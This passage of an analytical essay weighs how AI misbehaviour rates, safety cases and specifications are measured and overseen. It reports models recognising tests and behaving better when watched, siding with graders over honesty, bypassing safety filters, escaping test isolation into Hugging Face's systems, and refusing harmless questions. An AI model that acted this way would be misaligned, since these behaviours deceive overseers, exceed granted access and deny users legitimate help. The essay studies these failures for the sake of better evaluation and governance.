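The rate in the second row is roughly the lowest that OpenAI expects its method to measure. The company also warns that a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. At the hypothetical scale, that failure would happen ten times a day.

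Researchers can extrapolate some way beyond their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to draw out a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as they add questions, so they can forecast what will appear with up to 1,000 times as many questions. The method works only for behaviour they have thought to look for.

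Counting also gives all harmful acts equal weight. Ten useful answers a day to people planning poisonings would be far worse than ten thousand insulting replies. Whoever defines "harmful" for the grader decides whether both belong in the same total. The next section covers who decides that a rate is low enough.

### Inconsistency and wrong goals

Suppose two AI agents each delete a customer's files without permission in 100 of 10,000 tasks, so both have a failure rate of 1 per cent. Agent A has roughly a one in 100 chance of doing this on any task. Agent B does it whenever the files contain complaints about its work, which they do in 100 of the tasks.

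A and B need different remedies. If the customer runs A five times and accepts a deletion only when most of the runs agree, A's fault almost disappears. The same check wouldn't fix B, because all five runs would delete the complaints. B's failure rate also depends on how many customers complain, so it would rise after a bad week even if nobody changed the software.

A system with the wrong goal can behave perfectly until conditions change. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment for national security, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and kept running right, a fault that no number of tests on the original levels would have exposed.

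Companies sometimes report how often a model misbehaves separately from why it does so. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it checked. That threshold is one in 10,000, the same figure as in the invented example. The company added that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation matters more than the rate for predicting what the model would do with greater access, and it depends on somebody's reading of the transcripts.

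### The Hot Mess paper

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two faults with statistics. They worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Bias, in their sense, is how far a model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For software repairs, they score an attempt 1 for each automatic check it passes and 0 for each it fails. An invented example with a single check shows how the measure works.

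| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 answers to most questions.

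The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared answers to the same question. The half of the answers with longer reasoning was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more incoherent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was less clear.

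In another experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for most actions because they can't be undone and retried.

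They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had known right answers, and they expect that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve.

### What the critics said

LessWrong writer RobertM disputes this conclusion in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its errors would count as almost entirely incoherent, but that wouldn't show that the model had no harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that a small model may be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to answer correctly, not because it has a wrong goal.

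In the discussion below the post, the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. But they defended the basic idea, arguing that a wrong goal that changes from one run to the next should be less dangerous than one that every run shares. They also argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted.

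That last reply works only if the tests reveal the deception, because a model that answers correctly whenever it is being measured contributes no bias. Another commenter added that good players of many games, such as poker, have to randomise, so a model that skilfully pursued a harmful goal could still score as incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the comparison between short and long answers to the same question. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly reach more of the available answers than a short one, so the variation in answers might come from the question rather than the model. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that incoherence is several faults with different causes and fixes.

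The paper provides good evidence that, on long tasks with a known right answer, a large share of errors differ from one attempt to the next. It provides weak evidence about models that hide a goal or learned from a badly chosen reward, the cases that most worry people who study misalignment.

### Consistency across repeated tries

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed more directly from reliability engineering. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to devise 12 measures of AI agents' consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on general assistance and customer service, running each task five times. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

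Their measure of consistent outcomes for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the maximum, because its user can predict the outcome. Consistency is therefore valuable only when the agent also has some other good quality.

Rabanser and colleagues state the limits of their measures more plainly than most documents on military autonomy do. They exclude value alignment, use "safety" only for limits on the damage an agent does when it breaks a rule, and keep safety out of the overall score so that an average can't hide a rare disaster. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user did not intend.

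*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Google team, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the team estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

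The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

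That split resembles the one between bias and variance, but a model that always miscounts mugs has a perception problem rather than a wrong goal. As RobertM argued, consistent failure is not enough to show misalignment.

The team kept only questions that at least one model got wrong in its trials, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors than the study found. The volunteers who checked the original questions got 91 per cent of them right, but each volunteer answered any given question only once, so the study does not show that people are more consistent than the models.

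The team also had to decide whether refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues scored refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. Doing so lowered the model's result on the stricter measure from 67 to 63 per cent. They published both figures, so readers who do not consider over-caution a failure can use the higher one.

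### Shared faults and changing systems

In fault trees for aircraft, engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures. Suppose a company has one AI model write its payment instructions and a second check them, and each misses one fraudulent invoice in 100. If they err independently, one in 10,000 gets past both. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss every invoice the first misses, leaving the rate at one in 100.

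Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three companies, and in one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of them failed the same variant but the other three variants caused little trouble. Grading raises a similar concern. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to grade other GPT-5 models and could have missed faults that the whole family shares.

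Copies of one model also make the same errors at the same time. If 10,000 clerks each have a small chance of misreading a new tax form, a few will misread it, whereas 10,000 copies of one model may all misread it on the same morning, even if their average error rate over the year is lower than the clerks'.

The second problem is that the system keeps changing. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent in commercial use through several software updates. After one update in April, the agent's overall quality score rose, but so did its rate of critical failures, by 4.7 percentage points. A company that tracked only the quality score would have considered the update a success. It was impossible to tell from the log of changes whether a later shift in quality came from the update, an unrecorded change or a different mix of users.

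### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better during a test, which reliability engineers have never had to worry about with a valve. This can happen because the model's training data includes a great deal about AI tests, and it can often detect when it is in one. In some alignment tests, according to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

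The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates but did not always put this into words, so someone reading the model's written reasoning would miss some cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that test recognition has already affected alignment evaluation results.

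Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but behaves in the rest as it does in ordinary use. A measured rate of one harmful act in 10,000 would mean a true rate of one in 2,000, or 50,000 acts a day at the scale of the earlier example. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero. Running more tests would not correct this error, because a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

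OpenAI's use of old conversations is partly a response to this. When its researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. The simulated conversations are an advance in measuring common misbehaviour, but rare and severe misbehaviour seldom turns up in sampled conversations. Researchers still need artificial tests for it, which models recognise most easily.

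For the worst outcomes, companies therefore rely on judgement. After incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Nobody could check that assessment the way they could check a failure rate, but giving a number would have implied that the company had evidence it lacked.

### Siding with the grader

Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way anyway. It is more serious if training has taught the model to satisfy whoever is scoring. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training reinforces those that score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will look identical to one that does what the grader rewards.

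In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) found a way to separate the effect of what a grader rewards from the effect of what a developer prefers. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

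The team did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. Each figure in the table comes from about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

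The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also generally rose during training, while preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they show that ordinary capability training can produce this tendency without anyone intending it.

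A high alignment score then loses its value as evidence. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate models follow the grader and 90 follow their developers' intentions. If a test catches eight of the ten and passes all the others, only two of the 92 models that pass are grader-followers. But grader-followers are good at working out what a test rewards, and if all ten pass, the developers learn nothing from the test. Højmark and colleagues draw the same conclusion about alignment evaluations, and add that training against the bad behaviour may only teach a model more about what graders reward. Models can sometimes recognise their method as a test too. GPT-5.5 did so when presented with a conflict between users and the grader, and gave the users what they wanted.

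The grader acts as the specification here, so a model that does whatever scores well passes verification but may fail validation. A failure rate calculated from the grader's own scores cannot show that the grader rewards the wrong thing.

### When better software makes it worse

CNAS argues that misalignment poses risks "beyond mere unreliability", for three reasons. Making a misaligned system more capable may worsen its results. The fault may go undetected during development. Its errors are also more likely to compound, because the system keeps working towards the wrong objective and may resist correction.

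Suppose every enemy truck in the training footage for the truck-hunting drone was in a convoy, and the software learned to hunt convoys. It does very well in trials against enemy convoys. A better camera and a faster processor would reduce an ordinary fault, such as blurred images, but they would help this drone find more convoys, including those carrying food aid.

The claim that capability makes things worse describes a possibility, and the record so far is mixed. CNAS itself reports that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models and unusually prone to cheating on their tasks, but that later models from both companies were more capable still and misbehaved less. Developers can evidently reduce the misbehaviour they measure, but because models can recognise tests, it is harder to know how much they have reduced the rest.

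The working paper also shows that what counts as a failure depends heavily on whose intentions are the standard. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while military and intelligence work requires secrecy, deception and force, ordered by people with the authority to do so. The same lie could be a failure in a shopping assistant and a success in a military system. CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing attempts" among the forms misalignment could take. If a model reported an unlawful order to an inspector, its commander might record the report as a failure, but the inspector might not.

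Misalignment, defined by what developers or users intended, therefore leaves out harm that somebody intended, as the Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" does.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Despite these limits, measurements can show that a stated rate is wrong, as they did for the M85 and for some of OpenAI's forecasts. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They published the error and traced it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can work to reduce.

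Rates also show trends. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially after a release, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult questions. The forecasts did less well when little had changed. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it.

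Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the rates themselves. In the study of business emails, two other AI graders put the overall rate at 11.5 and 10.4 per cent instead of 12.6, but ranked the 13 models in nearly the same order. Such comparisons are reliable only if every model faces the same fair test. Anthropic cautions that when its researchers search for scenarios that make particular models misbehave, a lower rate for another model may mean only that nobody has found the right scenario for it.

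Outsiders can do some of this checking. OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. A researcher with access to a model could therefore challenge a misbehaviour rate that was ten times too low, without seeing private conversations.

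## Safety thresholds and specifications for frontier AI

Aircraft makers and arms contractors usually work to requirements that a regulator or customer has set or approved. The companies that build frontier models mostly write their own, including how a model should behave and how low the risk must be before they carry on training it. OpenAI, for example, publishes rates of misbehaviour that outsiders can challenge, but it wrote the list of what counts as misbehaviour.

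### The Model Spec as an engineering requirement

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It serves roughly the same purpose as a requirements document for an aircraft. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), publishing it lets people judge whether a model's behavior is "a bug or a feature". For example, people need to know what OpenAI intended before they can call a model's refusal to write an insulting poem a fault.

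OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither users nor the developers who build products on the models can override them. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb. Other rules are defaults that apply until somebody asks for something else, so the model may mock a user who asks it to.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises.

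| Value | What OpenAI wants from the model |
| --- | --- |
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety boundaries and allow for foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act |
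| Care | Attend to the circumstances of those affected, follow relevant norms and do dependable work |

Hardly anyone objects to any of these values on its own. The moral choices appear when the values conflict, and OpenAI states several of those choices openly. In March it gave the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI also does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It reasons that a company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed only the instructions the company thought good for society.

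The October version applies similar reasoning to a user's own mistakes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the model points out that a user may regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

These are absorbed questions. Someone who thinks a model should discourage tobacco companies can find the example, read the reason and argue with it.

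Other choices are easier to miss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the old list of risks separated misaligned goals from execution errors, while the new one puts both under failures that originate with the model. These two faults need different remedies. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override, though this may change little in practice. Mowshowitz could find these edits because OpenAI publishes each version.

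### What a compliance score can show

OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests, with its March post, along with a chart of how well successive models comply with each section of the Model Spec. The tests are meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI believes the scores rose mainly because the models improved, with a small effect from judging older models by newer rules.

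Suppose such a test has 200 rules with three prompts for each, and a model passes 570 of the 600, or 95 per cent. The score could show that a new model has got worse at one section, or that it reads a rule differently from the people who wrote it. It shows very little about any single rule, because a model that passes all three prompts for a rule could still have a failure rate as high as 63 per cent on that rule, at 95 per cent confidence.

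OpenAI can also change the requirement. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec to make them agree. If the company rewrote a rule so that 12 of the 30 failures now complied, the score would rise from 95 to 97 per cent without any change to the model. The rewrite may be justified, since a specification can be wrong. Engineers also revise requirements for good reasons, but an aircraft maker that wants a looser requirement has to persuade an airworthiness authority.

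Hard cases matter most, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when values conflict. If the tests use similar cases, a model could score well without anyone learning how it handles such conflicts.

A perfect compliance score would verify only that the model does what OpenAI wrote down. Compliance scores can't establish whether OpenAI wrote down the right things, which is a question of validation.

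### Whose values, and by what process

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, addressed that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguishes several things a model could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A model that follows one may go against another. For example, a smoker who asks for the nearest cigarette shop has given an instruction that goes against their interests.

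Gabriel thinks people with different moral beliefs need principles that they can endorse despite disagreeing, and a fair way to choose them. He doesn't think the main task is to discover the true morality and install it, because people who hold other moral beliefs would have no reason to accept the result. He considers three ways to choose the principles. People could look for principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Or they could combine everyone's views by voting or a similar method.

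The tobacco rule looks different under each approach. There may be little shared ground on it beyond the law. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the entrepreneur or a future smoker might want the model to mention the risks. The result of a vote would depend on whether only OpenAI's customers took part.

OpenAI's process is internal. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" gives final approval. The company collects public feedback and says it has made many changes because of it, but outsiders have no vote. OpenAI is still much more open than the Pentagon, which has not published its "acceptable" level of failure, but a reader who objects to one of OpenAI's rules can't tell who at the company approved it.

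Users who dislike the Spec have some influence because they can choose another company's model, but that doesn't help people whom the model affects without their ever using it, like the villagers under the drone's flight path.

### Khlaaf and West on the word "safety"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the older engineering language protected a public decision, and that AI developers kept the words but abandoned the protection. Critics usually make a different complaint, that engineering language conceals moral decisions.

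The history of safety thresholds begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors. Starr helped found risk analysis, the study of what could go wrong, how badly and how often. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone has to act. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

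Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. On an individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total days lost are the same. Starr thought democracies mix this scale with a societal one, whereas autocracies and military organisations rely too much on the societal scale, which protects the regime rather than the person.

Khlaaf and West argue that the United States set its safety thresholds largely through democratic deliberation, even during the nuclear arms race. No comparable process has set a threshold for AI. Developers have therefore chosen their own levels of risk, and justify them by citing a race with China and speculating about human extinction. Khlaaf and West call the accompanying change in vocabulary "safety revisionism".

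- **Safety** in engineering means freedom from intolerable risk to people, the environment or important assets. AI developers often use the word for alignment with human intentions, or for limits on what a model is capable of.
- **A safety case** shows that a system meets a threshold somebody has already set. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, developers use a safety case to set the target itself.
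- **Red-teaming** in computer security is a staged attack on an organisation to test how well it responds. In AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

An engineer can put a number on a safety claim. An emergency shutdown at "safety integrity level 3" may fail at most one in 1,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West object that developers who claim a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" don't say how probable a catastrophe may be or what would count as one. They also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

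They worry most about weapons and other military uses. An official who reads "safety case" in a supplier's document may assume that it meets the military standard of that name. General tests are no substitute for that standard, since a model that solves puzzles well may still be bad at identifying targets. They compare this to aviation, where an authority certifies a particular design rather than testing vehicles in general.

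The criticism of vocabulary is convincing, and readers can check it by comparing the definitions. It also explains how US Vice President JD Vance could dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on the older kind of safety. But the older vocabulary leaves out some ethical questions too. Khlaaf and West describe military testing as a way to prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the law. Restoring the thresholds they want would not resolve the categorical objections to autonomous weapons.

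### Where the older thresholds came from

Their historical claim is weaker. The threshold they quote as an example is Starr's own recommendation for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, equal to the everyday risks people normally accept, and a design target of one per 100 million. In a country of 300 million people, the upper limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the target would allow three. Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked to commercialise reactors, was suggesting how many deaths from reactors the public should accept, which goes beyond estimating the risk. He could fairly reply that he only recommended a limit and did not impose one.

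America's nuclear regulator adopted safety goals in 1986, after inviting public comment. This supports Khlaaf and West, since appointed officials, rather than the reactor builders, made the decision, and did so in public. But the goals came almost three decades after the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, so regulators had already licensed most of the country's reactors without an agreed numerical goal.

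Aviation fits their account less well. The British regulators who set the one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde relied partly on rough estimates, and nobody seems to have asked passengers. Defence fits it worst, because military officials accept weapons risks on behalf of the public, often without publishing the level. Starr grouped military organisations with autocracies.

Safety thresholds in nuclear power and civil aviation were set less democratically than Khlaaf and West suggest, but the authority that set them was separate from the companies that had to meet them, and it published the numbers. A citizen who thought a threshold too loose could complain to a regulator about a specific figure. Frontier AI has neither a separate authority to set thresholds nor published numbers from one.

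### General-purpose models and harms without a record

Defenders of the AI companies raise the serious objection that the old thresholds do not fit, because a threshold applies to a defined use and a general-purpose model has millions of uses. Khlaaf and West answer that regulators should judge each use by its own standards. This works well where the use already has a standard. If a hospital lets a model calculate drug doses, it can hold the model to the error rate it demands of any other dosing software, whatever else the model is used for.

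It works badly for harm that arises before anyone has put the model to use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had told them to target. Khlaaf and West wrote in 2025 that claims about models undermining safety measures rested on hypothetical scenarios, but this incident was real. It gives developers good reason to include such behaviour in a safety case, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

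Starr's limits are based on comparisons with familiar risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, so they are a poor guide to unprecedented harm. If an AI system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody on Earth, each person's risk would be exactly at Starr's upper limit, yet hardly anyone would accept it. Regulators who distinguish societal risk from individual risk can set a stricter limit for events that kill many people at once. But they would have no way to show that a system met it, because by the rule of three, showing a rate of one catastrophe in 100 million years would take 300 million years without one.

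The poor fit is a reason to negotiate new thresholds and to use evidence other than accident statistics, but not to let developers choose the thresholds. If anything, the public has a stronger claim to choose them when a harm would fall on everyone.

### How a frontier safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not undermine its developers' control over it". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and argues that the smaller claims together establish the main one. In a good case, the developer also lists the reasons the argument might fail and explains how it has dealt with them.

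Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that the evaluation company thinks a developer must be able to make confidently. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The table adds the kind of evidence a developer could offer and an obvious doubt about it.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Doubt |
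| --- | --- | --- |
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of changes to training | A grader may have rewarded it in ways nobody noticed |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | Results of tests and red-teaming | The model may have recognised the tests |
| The model never attempted it inside the company | Monitoring logs | The monitors may have missed an attempt |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Trials of the monitors, and samples of the model's written reasoning | The model may not write down the reasoning that matters |

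The claims depend on each other. A clean log supports the third claim only if the fourth is true. An engineer who gave each claim a one in 100 chance of being wrong and multiplied the four figures would get a one in 100 million chance that all four are wrong. That figure would be badly misleading, because one undetected habit of hiding could undermine three of the claims at once.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the closest published examples to a finished case. The February 2026 report addressed the danger that Anthropic's models could automate AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Its main claim was that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence the public could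 not see, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

In the next round, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. The disagreement matters because an early warning exists so that people can act before the risk is high. Anthropic set the threshold, so it was also deciding when that warning should come.

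OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. AI safety cases borrow the written argument, the search for hazards and the investigation of incidents, but they lack three things that make the argument convincing in other fields.

An aviation authority can refuse a certificate, whereas an AI developer judges for itself whether its safety case is good enough to continue. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and has asked governments to set requirements.

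Frontier AI also has no long operating history. New airliners resemble their predecessors, but OpenAI expects each new level of AI capability to bring unfamiliar complexity. Even a long operating history would not be enough to establish safety, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

Finally, there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a plan for common thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before proceeding. OpenAI wants the first threshold to concern how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open where the threshold lies and how to pass it.

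The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training to improve safety after a run of incidents. This is evidence against the idea that developers talk about safety only to speed up development, though each company made the decision itself.

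### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Six METR employees had started by mid-October, with access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators therefore get deep access to that information and share evidence and conclusions about the risks.

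OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whose work is narrower in scope. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of those two organisations' assessments.

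| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report. METR can disclose that redactions happened and whether its findings depend on them. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Anything learned from talking to employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. |
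| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. A board committee gets the full report. |

These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic made no redactions. METR's later disagreement about the early warning threshold also shows that an assessor can publicly contradict the company it assesses.

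Readers still have to rely on trust because of the redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it, and nobody outside can check.

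Critics doubt that these assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because METR has social ties to AI companies' employees, works in a building that hosts some of them, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with banking is generous, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement breaks Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

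The restriction on internal models could matter most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model privately, long before release, and that testing the finished product could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce finds a problem in a model while it is still in private use, OpenAI's board committee will hear about it, but the public may not.

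The assessors' published tasks also concern OpenAI's claims more than its requirements. Apollo will check for behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, and Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation. Nobody has asked either to assess whether those intentions are fair to people who never use the model, or how much risk those people would accept.
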